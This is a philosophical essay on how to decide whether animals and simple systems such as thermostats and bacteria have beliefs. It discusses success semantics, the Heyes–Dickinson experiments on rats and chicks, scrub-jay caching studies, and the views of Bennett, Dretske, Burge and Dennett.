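Fodor grants that Bermúdez is no behaviourist, but argues that he repeats behaviourist mistakes from the 1950s and 1960s. One is to look for operational criteria, meaning rules for telling from the evidence whether a creature has a certain mental state. Fodor points out that scientific theories don't usually provide such rules. Physicists may never find a way to test string theory, but that doesn't affect whether strings exist. Similarly, dogs might think in an inner language even if nobody ever learned to decipher it.

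Fodor is right that a method for discovering what a dog believes is different from a theory of what makes it so, but success semantics can serve as both. Whether digging in the corner would get the dog a meal is a fact about the dog and the yard, even if nobody is watching. The theory is also compatible with an inner language. If there is a sentence in the dog's head, something has to make it about food in the corner, and the success of the actions it causes might do that.

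Fodor's objection to Bermúdez's account of desire is harder to answer. He argues that satisfying a desire at best ends the desire and may not end the behaviour. An animal that gets food will keep scrounging if it also means to hoard some. Sometimes even the desire persists, since eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them. Fodor recalls that the psychologist Clark Hull defined drives in much the same way around 1950 and that critics used the peanut example against him. Bermúdez requires that the behaviour end "in the right way", but someone would have to explain what the right way is without just saying "by satisfying the desire". Whyte's account of simple desires doesn't help, because it also requires that the desire go away. It might be better to follow Bennett and identify a desire by what an animal keeps working for as its condition changes, but this would mean giving up Bermúdez's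 definition.

Fodor also doubts that there are two fundamentally different kinds of mind, because babies turn into speakers. He argues that to learn English, a baby has to learn that the words "it's raining" express the thought that it's raining, and it is hard to see how a baby could learn this if it couldn't think about thoughts.

Butterfill questions why a lack of language should limit thought in the way Bermúdez describes. Bermúdez holds that a thought containing "not" requires an ability to think about whether other thoughts are true. But someone who thinks that the cat is not here seems to be thinking about a cat, and Butterfill cannot see what role the ability to think about other thoughts plays. Bermúdez also argues, by ruling out the alternatives, that only public sentences could let a creature think about its thoughts. But he admits he has little idea what form nonlinguistic thoughts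 take, so he can hardly have ruled out that form as an alternative.

Butterfill also argues that Bermúdez's account conflicts with developmental psychology. The psychologist Renée Baillargeon designed her experiments to show that infants form hypotheses about physical events and revise them as older learners do. Bermúdez allows infants only "protoinference", a simpler process that excludes testing hypotheses. He describes his book as a step towards a conceptual foundation for such research, but Butterfill replies that the book contradicts Baillargeon's explanations.

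Despite these criticisms, one can still assign contents by success, because the dog's dig succeeds under the same conditions whether or not dogs can think about thoughts. But the criticisms do weaken the claim that the theory suits creatures without language better than it suits people. If infants reason as adults do, whatever makes success semantics wrong for adults probably makes it wrong for infants too.

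### Flexible use of information

Starzak and Newen first ask how freely an animal can use a piece of information, and only then what the information is about. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. An observer who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict fairly exactly what it will do. Knowing that Harry believes the sun is shining is much less useful for predicting what he will do, since he may go to the beach for a tan or stay at home for fear of skin cancer. On their account, beliefs are states that carry information without being tied to any one response, and that can combine with different desires and with other information.

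*What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), an announcement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, lists four criteria. The animal must have information about the world, be able to use it flexibly, hold it in separate parts, and be able to recombine those parts in new ways. Scrub jays meet all four. In Nicola Clayton's experiments, jays hid worms and peanuts and kept track of what they had hidden, where and when. Hungry jays went first to the worms, which they prefer, but once enough time had passed for the worms to spoil, they went to the peanuts. Jays that noticed a rival watching them hide food later moved the food.

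Starzak and Newen treat belief as a matter of degree. Vervet monkeys have a different escape response for each type of predator (eagles, snakes and leopards), but they use what they know about social relations in many ways. Their representations of social relations are therefore more belief-like than their representations of predators.

Starzak and Newen argue that Stich asks for more precision about the content of beliefs than people expect of one another. In an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother reports that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Her report explains the crying even if Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. Listeners also adjust for who holds the belief. When they hear that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, they don't assume that she can define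 "uncle". Stich could object that a dog shares far less with us than a child does. Starzak and Newen answer that many animals share basic human abilities, such as recognising objects and treating them as permanent, and that this is enough for a rough description of a belief to explain what an animal does.

The flexibility test and success semantics both support crediting the jays with beliefs, but they can give different results for the piping plover. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, the plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. It can learn that particular people are harmless. The display is useful if and only if the intruder is a threat to the nest, so the plover believes that the intruder is a threat, according to Ramsey's formula. Starzak and Newen disagree, because learning changes only what sets off the display, and the display is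 the only thing the plover does with the information. Ramsey's chicken seems to fail their standard too, since it also does only one thing with what it has learned.

The gap is smaller for versions of success semantics that compare actions across several desires, as in the case of the farm dog and the pond. With the plover, an observer would have only one action to go on, so she could not tell whether the bird represents a predator, a threat to its eggs or something to be led away. She can distinguish such contents only when one state serves several desires, which is also what makes a state belief-like according to Starzak and Newen.

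Bermúdez adds a condition that excludes some animals the flexibility test would partly admit. He holds that an animal makes a real decision only if it chooses on the basis of consequences. Carruthers, who accepts most of Bermúdez's case for animal thought, objects that this condition excludes navigation. A Tunisian desert ant can zigzag for up to a hundred metres in search of food, then head straight back to its nest. It can later return directly to the same food, so it uses information about location both to forage and to get home. Carruthers adds that a thirsty person who walks to the fridge for a beer doesn't think of walking as a cause of getting beer either. Starzak and Newen don't discuss this ant's navigation, but they credit honeybees with a simple kind of belief, since bees learn the sun's path and track the direction of food relative to it.

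The two methods can also give different results when an animal is clearly flexible but the content of its belief is unclear. A researcher might see a crow use something it learned yesterday in three new ways today. Starzak and Newen would let her conclude that the crow has beliefs before she knew whether this one was about the food, the box or the person who filled it. With success semantics, she would first have to work out what all three uses needed to succeed.

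## Experiments on whether an animal's action rests on a belief

An action can succeed without resting on a belief about what it will achieve. A woman reading at dusk may switch on the light because she wants to see the page and knows what the switch does. She may also flick a switch whenever she walks into a dark room, without thinking about light. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, uses this example to distinguish goal-directed actions, which depend on what the agent expects to get, from habits, which a familiar cue triggers. Both normally light the room, but if the switch breaks, someone acting from habit may keep flicking it. Nelson also cites a man who set out to fetch his car but, as he passed through the back porch, stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket.

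The observer of the dog and the buried sausage assumed that the dog dug because of some belief and tried to find out which one. But a dog that had often found food in that corner might run there and dig out of habit whenever it came into the yard. Its digging would get it a meal under the same conditions as digging based on a belief, so the observer would assign content to a belief the dog didn't have.

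### Testing for a desire and for a belief

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for whether an animal's action rests on a belief and a desire. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson 1995) restates the idea behind the tests, which is that an action calls for an explanation by belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from both and that the two together make it rational. The desire is for some outcome, such as a sugar pellet. The belief, which they call instrumental, is that the action causes access to that outcome.

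To test for the desire, an experimenter makes the outcome less attractive and sees whether the animal does less to get it. She might train a rat to press a lever for pellets, then take the lever away and let the rat eat its fill of them, or let it eat some and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. She then returns the lever but delivers no pellets. If she did deliver them, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a habit might weaken. A rat that presses less from the start must therefore be drawing on two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are no longer worth having.

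An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever because it believes that pressing brings food by changing what pressing causes. On an omission schedule, food arrives as long as the rat leaves the lever alone, and pressing cancels or delays it. Nelson reports that this can sharply reduce pressing in some circumstances.

The first test isn't enough by itself, because a rat with no idea of what pressing does might still avoid the lever if it reminds the rat of the pellets that made it ill. The beliefs that pressing brings food and that pressing prevents food both link pressing to food, but they should lead a hungry rat to act in opposite ways. An omission schedule can test whether the rat is sensitive to that difference.

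Neither test requires the animal to think about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes people who see that the last bus is about to leave and start running. They may not know whether they are running to reach the bus in time or to make the driver notice them and wait. Their running still has a purpose, and there are reasons for it. Butterfill thinks infants, dogs and rats act purposively in this way, although none shows any sign of reflecting on reasons.

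### Rats that no longer want the reward

In a 1980 experiment that Nelson describes, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In one session every press earned a pellet. In four more half-hour sessions, a pellet became available at irregular intervals averaging a minute. Adams then used lithium chloride to give some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. When he returned these rats to the lever without any pellets, they pressed as much as rats that had no aversion. The treatment had worked, since they pressed less than the others once pellets began to arrive again, but without pellets they had kept pressing out of habit.

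Adams showed in 1982 that the amount of training could determine whether rats pressed less for food pellets after acquiring an aversion to them. He stopped training some rats after 100 rewarded presses and others after 500, then gave half of each group the aversion. It reduced pressing among the rats with 100 rewarded presses but made no difference among those with 500. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the same progression, from goal-directed pressing after limited training to habit after overtraining. Machine-learning researchers similarly distinguish model-free choice, which relies on learned values alone, from model-based choice, which uses a model of what actions lead to.

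Besides practice, the type of reward can affect whether an action becomes a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, and five presses earned a reward. Six rats worked for sugar solution and seven for grain pellets. Before each test, the experimenters let the rats fill up on either their own reward or a different one. After a single training session, the rats pressed less when they had filled up on their own reward (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than one time in 20). With further training, the rats that worked for sugar quickly formed a habit, while those that worked for pellets kept adjusting their pressing to whether they wanted the pellets.

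Nelson found that habits form as rats settle into a steady rate of pressing. When he then changed the size of the reward or how often it came, even overtrained rats became sensitive to its value again. They may have known all along what pressing would get them, or the change may have made them relearn it. Either way, a rat that fails the desire test may still believe that pressing brings pellets. The failure shows only that any such belief isn't guiding the pressing.

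A rat can also fail such a test because the experimenter has misjudged what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson give an example from Dickinson's own work with G. R. Dawson. Rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry changed their behaviour when thirsty only if they had previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently hadn't learned what either was worth to a thirsty rat. An experimenter who assumed that thirst alone would change how much they valued the solution would have mistaken a goal-directed action for a habit.

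### Chicks that chased their food away

The best-known case in the debate over the belief test comes from a runway in which walking towards food drove it away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks that were four days old when their training began. They had hardly walked anywhere, since they lived in small cages that were dark for all but five minutes of every hour. They had learned to eat from a cup in the runway. During the tests, light sensors tracked each chick and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the other half it moved half as far. If a chick starts at a distance g from the cup and walks a distance s towards it, the new distance is:

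Cup moves twice as far: g − s + 2s = g + s

Cup moves half as far: g − s + s/2 = g − s/2

In the first case, every step towards the cup leaves the chick further from it. To eat, the chick has to walk away, which makes the cup follow at twice the chick's speed. If the chick starts at a distance g from the cup and retreats a distance s, the gap becomes g + s − 2s = g − s. A chick that starts 10 centimetres from the cup will therefore meet it after retreating 10 centimetres.

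Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and had one minute per trial to reach the cup. Only the cup moved for half of the chicks in each condition, while for the rest everything they could see moved with it.

| What moved | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved half as far | Trials on which chicks reached a cup that moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and everything else in view | 94% | 22% |

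The chicks in the first column also faced a moving cup, so the others didn't fail just because the cup moved. On the last day Hershberger switched off the motor, and all four groups reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials. Someone who saw only those trials would have had no reason to doubt that the chicks knew how to get food.

One chick failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials, even when the cup and its surroundings moved twice as far as the chick did. It faced the wall and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away as the others did, but soon went back to sidestepping.

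Heyes and Dickinson deny that the chicks approached because they believed that approaching would get them to the food. A hundred trials gave the chicks ample evidence against such a belief, yet most of them kept running after the cup. Hershberger's explanation allows for more purpose. He proposes that a chick intends to make the cup loom larger in its view and that its legs then move automatically. On this account, the chick can choose what to approach but can't choose to walk away from it in order to reach it. The chick could still want the food and see where it is, so the experiment counts against an instrumental belief but doesn't rule out other beliefs.

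The experiment also raises a problem for Ramsey's formula. Approaching the cup is useful if and only if the cup moves less far than the chick, so the formula would count the approach itself as a belief that the cup moves less far. The chicks would then have kept this belief through a hundred trials in which it was false.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff both work in cognitive ethology, which Bekoff describes as a comparative, evolutionary and ecological study of animal minds. In 1995 they objected that the two tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Wild chicks never meet food that moves away at twice the chick's speed, and a chick that fails to cope with this may still be sensible about ordinary food. They also argued that nobody can test a claim about one belief in isolation,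 because changing some other assumption can always rescue the claim.

Heyes and Dickinson accept the point about isolated claims and say they never thought a single experiment could be decisive. They worry more that explanations by belief are too easy to defend against contrary evidence. People are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the sun by belief, so researchers need to specify what would count against such an explanation.

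One argument for testing animals in unnatural surroundings is that evolution fits behaviour to the conditions an animal usually meets, so in those conditions even behaviour that involves no belief will look rational. A researcher can therefore find out whether an animal is acting on a belief only by putting it where its usual behaviour no longer works. This is a good reason to use strange runways, but success in them is more informative than failure. An animal that adapts to an unnatural arrangement has shown that it can take account of what its actions cause, whereas one that fails might still do so elsewhere.

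Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks might have kept their belief because they did reach the food on about 30 per cent of trials. Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon on an omission schedule. A small visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. Then the experimenters arranged that any peck would cancel the food. Pecking died away over several trials, but once the pigeon stopped, food followed the signal again and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, getting food without pecking made it start pecking again.

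This seems a good answer, and it fits the chicks too. They could reach the cup only by moving away from it, so their successes were hardly evidence that approaching works. The pigeon did keep track of whether the signal had recently predicted food, pecking more when it had and less when it hadn't. It may have represented food as being on the way, even though it pecked regardless of what pecking did.

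Allen and Bekoff wanted to allow for states that represent something but don't affect behaviour through reasoning about means and ends. Their examples were a bee's "cognitive map" and the "search image" that helps a predator spot its prey. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that such a map represents something for the bee, and not only for the scientist studying it, unless it can guide behaviour that is rational given what the map represents.

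Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues that scientists shouldn't settle on a definition before comparing many cases. Chemists who had defined gold by its colour and hardness would have prejudged what gold was. He suggests looking for animals that can treat their own perceptions as misleading, and cites an anecdote about vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when a one-way mirror hid her. When the mothers were later released, they were aggressive towards males they had seen behaving badly. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. They may have suspected that someone was watching, but the anecdote doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as a learned wariness of the mirror.

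### Scrub jays and the age of their stores

Experimenters can also study an animal's natural behavior under carefully controlled conditions, as Clayton and Dickinson did in a 1998 experiment on food-hiding scrub jays. Each jay hid peanuts in one place and wax worms in another, in two sessions 120 hours apart. It could search both places four hours after the second session, when one food had been stored for 4 hours and the other for 124.

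Some of the jays had learned that worms were rotten after 124 hours. These birds searched first for the worms when the worms were 4 hours old, but first for the peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old. Clayton and Dickinson had emptied the stores and put in fresh sand, so the birds couldn't have found the right place by smell. A second group had always found fresh worms in training, because the experimenters secretly replaced the old ones. These birds still looked for worms after 124 hours, so the first group hadn't simply forgotten the older worms. The jays seem to have remembered what they had stored, where and how long ago, and combined this with what they had learned about how long worms stay fresh.

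### Changing what an animal wants and what its actions do

In the example of the farm dog and the pond, the observer had to imagine the dog having different desires. Outcome devaluation lets an experimenter change what a real animal wants without changing its information about the lever. If a rat presses the lever just as much whatever it wants, the experimenter has no differences in behaviour from which to infer the content of a belief. The piping plover, with its single display, poses a similar problem.

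Bermúdez's utility conditions can exist whether or not anything in the animal represents them, and the belief test addresses this drawback. The chicks would have reached the cup if it had moved a shorter distance than they did, but most of them kept approaching when it moved further. A hungry rat that stops pressing when pressing starts to reduce the food it gets is sensitive to whether its action works, which is some evidence that it represents what the action does.

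The rat's belief is about the result of its own action, which is the kind of content that González de Prado Salas thought success semantics could handle. The jays' memories come closer to beliefs about how things are, since a bird that remembered worms in a certain place could search there or somewhere else, depending on how much time had passed. But Clayton and Dickinson didn't change what searching caused, so their experiment doesn't show whether the jays had the instrumental belief that searching gets them food.

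## The objection that thermostats and bacteria would have beliefs

The liberality objection is the charge that a criterion grants beliefs to things that plainly have none. Few people mind crediting a rat or a scrub jay with beliefs, but a thermostat also does something that succeeds under one condition and fails under another, much like the dog's digging. If that is enough for belief, thermostats have beliefs.

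### A thermostat and a bacterium

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett describes a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes when the thermostat cools to 66 and opens when it warms to 70.

Suppose an observer treats the thermostat as she treated the dog. The internal state is the bend in the strip, and the output is the closing of the switch, which starts the boiler. She also has to identify a desire, and by Bermúdez's definition the thermostat wants the room to be warm, because warmth ends the heating. Starting the boiler satisfies this desire if the room is cold and the boiler works. If she sets aside boiler failure as one more possible obstacle, the bent strip is a belief that the room is cold. This belief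 can be false. If the thermostat hangs beside a draughty window, the strip may cool while the rest of the room is at 75 degrees, and the boiler will heat a room that is already hot.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food quite well, although nobody built it to do anything. It swims by spinning several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction.

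The cell tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, although it cannot steer towards the food. Receptors on its surface bind aspartate, an amino acid it can use as food. As they bind more, an enzyme called CheA becomes less active and attaches fewer phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached makes the filaments turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble, so with less of it the cell runs for longer. Other enzymes then gradually reset the receptors, and the effect fades unless the concentration keeps rising. The cell therefore responds to the difference between the concentration now and a few seconds ago. Its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it, so on average it drifts towards the food.

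In the bacterium, the internal state is a low level of CheY with phosphate attached, and the output is to keep swimming straight. Swimming straight is useful if and only if there is more food ahead, so by Ramsey's formula the bacterium believes there is. It too can be wrong, since it also swims towards a chemical relative of aspartate that it can't use as food.

The two cases depend on different assumptions about success. The thermostat has a belief only if whatever stops a system's output counts as what the system wants. That assumption doesn't give the bacterium a desire for food, because its runs return to their usual length when the concentration stops rising, whether or not it has absorbed anything. The bacterium has a belief only if "useful" can mean useful for growing and dividing. Whyte's account of simple desires would exclude both, because success doesn't make either of them more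 likely to repeat what it did.

Both cases also depend on the premise that any state causing an output with a success condition is a belief that the condition holds. A defender of success semantics who drops this premise needs another way to say which systems have beliefs. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, allows that bacteria pursue goals in a minimal sense because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, but he adopts Starzak and Newen's much more demanding account of belief.

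### Several desires for one state

The farm dog's state B1 led it behind the barn for a drink, a swim or a chase, depending on what it wanted. The bend in the thermostat's strip serves only to keep the room warm. Turning the dial from 68 to 60 changes when the switch closes, but the thermostat still has only one kind of desire. Similarly, in the bacterium, aspartate, some sugars and several harmful chemicals all affect the level of CheY with phosphate attached, but that level affects only how often the cell tumbles.

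Success semantics already needs several desires to settle what a state is about. With only one, an observer can't tell whether the thermostat represents the room as cold or as in need of heating. But if having beliefs requires several desires, then the piping plover has none, and neither does Ramsey's chicken, the example that inspired the theory, at least on the evidence of the one thing each does.

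An engineer could also easily build a device that meets the condition by connecting one temperature sensor to a boiler, a skylight and a frost alarm, with separate settings for comfort, fresh air and protecting the pipes. The sensor's state would combine with several "desires" to produce different outputs, but the device would still seem to be three thermostats in one box. The dog is different because it can use what it knows about the pond in ways that nobody arranged in advance, and merely counting desires doesn't capture this difference.

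### No single link from stimulus to response

Bennett's proposal comes closer to it. He asks why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs when chemistry can explain it more deeply and precisely. He answers that explanations by belief can group together events that have nothing else in common. An animal may run, dig, climb or keep still to get food, prompted by all sorts of sights, smells and sounds. In every case, the animal had evidence that it could do something to get food, and did it. An observer who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even if she can't predict how.

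Bennett therefore requires that a single goal-based explanation cover some class of a system's inputs and outputs, and that no single mechanistic generalisation cover the same class. He calls this the unity condition. A mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. The thermostat fails the condition because the rule about 66 and 70 degrees covers everything it does. Bermúdez similarly reserves explanations by belief and desire for behaviour that no fixed link between stimulus and response can explain.

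In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett describes an animal much like the bacterium. Whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. Simple triggers can explain this, so the behaviour gives no reason to credit the animal with thoughts about food. *E. coli* has several kinds of receptor, but they all act on tumbling through CheY, so it probably fails the unity condition as well.

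The condition may also exclude some animals that look purposeful. When a chameleon catches a fly with its tongue, it is natural to say that it wants the fly. Suppose biologists found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett thinks people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and would be right to withdraw the claim. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still do so intentionally. Bennett replies that this depends on what triggers the movement. If many different clues trigger it, the creature can satisfy the condition, because no single sensory kind covers them all. If a single kind of stimulus always triggers it, he sees no reason to credit the creature with thoughts.

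Bennett's condition for belief depends on whether a single mechanism controls the animal's behaviour, not on whether anybody knows of it. Davidson misread him as saying that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered how it worked. An observer can still have good evidence that there is no single mechanism. If an animal digs, dodges and swims in pursuit of food, it is hard to believe that one mechanism controls all of this.

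However, a collection of reflexes can also pass this test. Imagine an insect with forty separate reflexes, each of which helps it get food in a particular situation. No single mechanistic generalisation covers them all, but "it does what it thinks will bring food" does. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, remarks that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms" (automatic responses). He thinks that no system, human or otherwise, tracks what is appropriate perfectly, and that some only approximate it better than others.

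A new situation could help to distinguish the insect from a more flexible animal. The insect's forty reflexes give no reason to expect a forty-first that suits the new situation. According to Dennett, Bennett accepts that we can expect further suitable responses only if something, such as evolution or learning, would tend to produce them. When a single animal faces something its ancestors never met, learning seems more likely than evolution to produce a suitable response.

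### A history of learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske made learning a requirement. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that Dretske places on an action:

- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with the feature.

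Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets, finds that they taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The correlation with red pellets helps explain why the state now causes pecking, since pecking in a state unrelated to the pellets would not have been rewarded so reliably. For Dretske, the state has come to represent red pellets, and the bird believes there are red pellets in front of it.

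Dretske's theory assigns the bird a slightly different belief from the one success semantics assigns. If someone replaced the pellets with red beads, pecking would fail, and both theories could count the belief as false. But if the pellets were red and tasted foul, the bird's belief that there were red pellets would be true for Dretske, even though pecking got it nothing good. Success semantics would instead assign the belief that there was something good to eat. A supporter of success semantics can adopt Dretske's requirement of learning without adopting his account of content.

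The learning requirement excludes the ordinary thermostat, because its maker connected the bimetallic strip to the switch. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have an internal state that is correlated with the season and causes the change, but it didn't learn to respond to that state. *E. coli* didn't learn to tumble less when aspartate increases, either. It resets its receptors over time, but this maintains an existing response rather than creating a new one.

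Butlin reports Dennett's complaint that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. An engineer chooses a thermostat's metal strip because its bending is correlated with temperature. Bacteria whose runs grew longer as aspartate increased presumably left more descendants, because more aspartate usually meant more food ahead. In both cases, as with the bird, the correlation helps to explain why the state causes the output. One can reply that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would be agents. Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying, since the requirement was supposed to settle whether to exclude them. He suggests a better reason, that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, or more generally from the information that shaped its initial form. He doesn't think this fully justifies the requirement, but he accepts it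 for the sake of argument.

Independence is a matter of degree, and a thermostat can have some. Some household models learn when people usually come home and start the heating beforehand. An internal clock state correlates with people's arrival, and the device learns to turn on the heating in that state because of the correlation. Such a thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because what is artificial isn't a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks. Butlin also thinks the three conditions are too weak, because they admit image classifiers, and he amends them to require that a system learn from the later effects of its outputs.

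The requirement may also exclude too much. A newborn goat will stop at the edge of a steep drop before it has ever fallen. Perhaps it has no belief about the drop, but then its reaction would become a belief only once learning played a part in it, even if the goat behaved no differently. A more extreme, imaginary case is Swampman, an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. It would talk and act like anyone else without having learned anything. Butlin accepts that it wouldn't be an agent at first. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, denies that the case is even the start of an objection to theories that explain content by biological purposes. He presents these theories as scientific reductions, so what people would say about an imaginary creature need not count against them. This may save Dretske's view from Swampman,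 but not from the goat, because the goat is a real case.

### Perception that stays constant

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Tyler Burge argues that representation is a distinct psychological kind that first appears in perception, and his criterion doesn't depend on the animal's past. According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature have conditions for being correct. He therefore denies that a state represents something merely because it reliably varies with it, even if that is the state's biological purpose. The bend in the thermostat's strip varies reliably with temperature, and the bacterium's level of CheY varies reliably with aspartate, but for Burge that doesn't make them representations.

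Perception adds constancy, which the textbook definition discussed in *Perceptual Constancy* treats as a kind of stability in perception. A white page in shadow may send less light to the eye than a grey page in the sun, but it still looks white. A friend who walks away casts a shrinking image on the retina but doesn't seem to shrink. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises Burge's view, constancies of shape, colour or distance let an organism represent an object in a way that doesn't depend on its momentary circumstances. The organism needs no language for this, but it must stand in a suitable causal relation to the object.

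The thermostat can't keep track of a thing while the stimulation from it varies. Cold air from the window and cold air throughout the room have the same effect on its bimetallic strip, so it can't tell them apart. The bacterium does slightly better because it responds to increases in aspartate against very different background levels. But it registers only a change in stimulation, and doesn't track a single lump of food as the stimulation from that lump varies.

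It is reasonable to want constancy in an account of belief, because a false belief gets the world wrong, so a believer must represent the world and not just register its own stimulation. But constancy may be neither sufficient nor necessary for belief. A digital camera can correct for yellow lamplight so that white paper comes out white, and nobody thinks the camera believes the paper is white. A smell-guided animal with no such constancies might still remember where food was and use the memory in several ways. Liang (2018), in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?*, argues from empirical research that perception of the external world, especially vision, isn't the most primitive type of objective representation.

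Burge's threshold, perceptual constancy, is also one for representation rather than belief. An animal could see an object as the same size at every distance and still respond to it in a single fixed way. Nanay distinguishes beliefs from pragmatic representations, such as those that guide a hand towards an apple, and these might involve constancies too. Constancy could therefore be necessary for belief, but it doesn't look sufficient.

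### Accepting thin beliefs

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy called the intentional stance. We predict what something will do by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and assuming it will act accordingly. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way as a believer, and he rejects the idea that we should first separate real believers from things that merely behave like them. The strategy works on people and most other mammals. It also works on clams, which stay shut for as long as they "believe" there is danger about, and to some extent on thermostats.

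It doesn't follow that everything has beliefs. A lectern doesn't, because the intentional stance adds nothing to what we can already predict about it. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move, but everyone knew that already.

Dennett is willing to give the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he argues that these beliefs have little content, because the thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat, and the same mechanism, attached to other devices, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He concludes that it can believe only that something or other is too much one way or the other.

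A thermostat's beliefs would become more specific if engineers gave it more connections to the world. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It could also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a water tank without rebuilding it. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, though others remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

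Success semantics can reasonably accept that a thermostat has a "belief" with hardly any content, because its single switch gives an observer very few success conditions to compare. The additions that would turn the device into a believer would also make its beliefs about something in particular.

Bennett agrees that belief is a matter of degree, but in his comments on Dennett he writes that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", and he thinks thermostats do. The two philosophers differ less than this suggests, because both hold that explanations by belief should reveal a pattern that other explanations miss. Dennett's example is Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they didn't notice that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a real pattern.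 An engineer who knows the rule about 66 and 70 degrees doesn't seem to miss any comparable pattern in the thermostat. By Dennett's own test for the lectern, there is little reason to credit the thermostat with beliefs, except as a convenience for people who don't know how it works.

### Agency and the choice of frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is an answer to whether a thermostat, considered by itself, is an agent. Writing about reinforcement learning, they start from four properties that other researchers have used to define an agent: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its actions to its inputs. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

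One could draw the thermostat's boundary to include the boiler or exclude it. Deciding whether the thermostat is the source of its actions requires a causal model, and the answer can change with the variables in the model. A fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The most difficult step is choosing which goal to attribute to a system. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees Celsius behaves as if that were its goal. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour face the same problem, because any behaviour is optimal if the reward for everything is zero.

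These choices also affect the contents that success semantics assigns. If the boiler counts as part of the surroundings, the world has to include a working boiler for the thermostat to succeed, and that condition may become part of the content of the thermostat's belief. If the boiler is instead part of the thermostat, a breakdown is an internal fault. If the thermostat's goal is just to close the switch whenever the strip bends far enough, a draughty window can't make its belief false.

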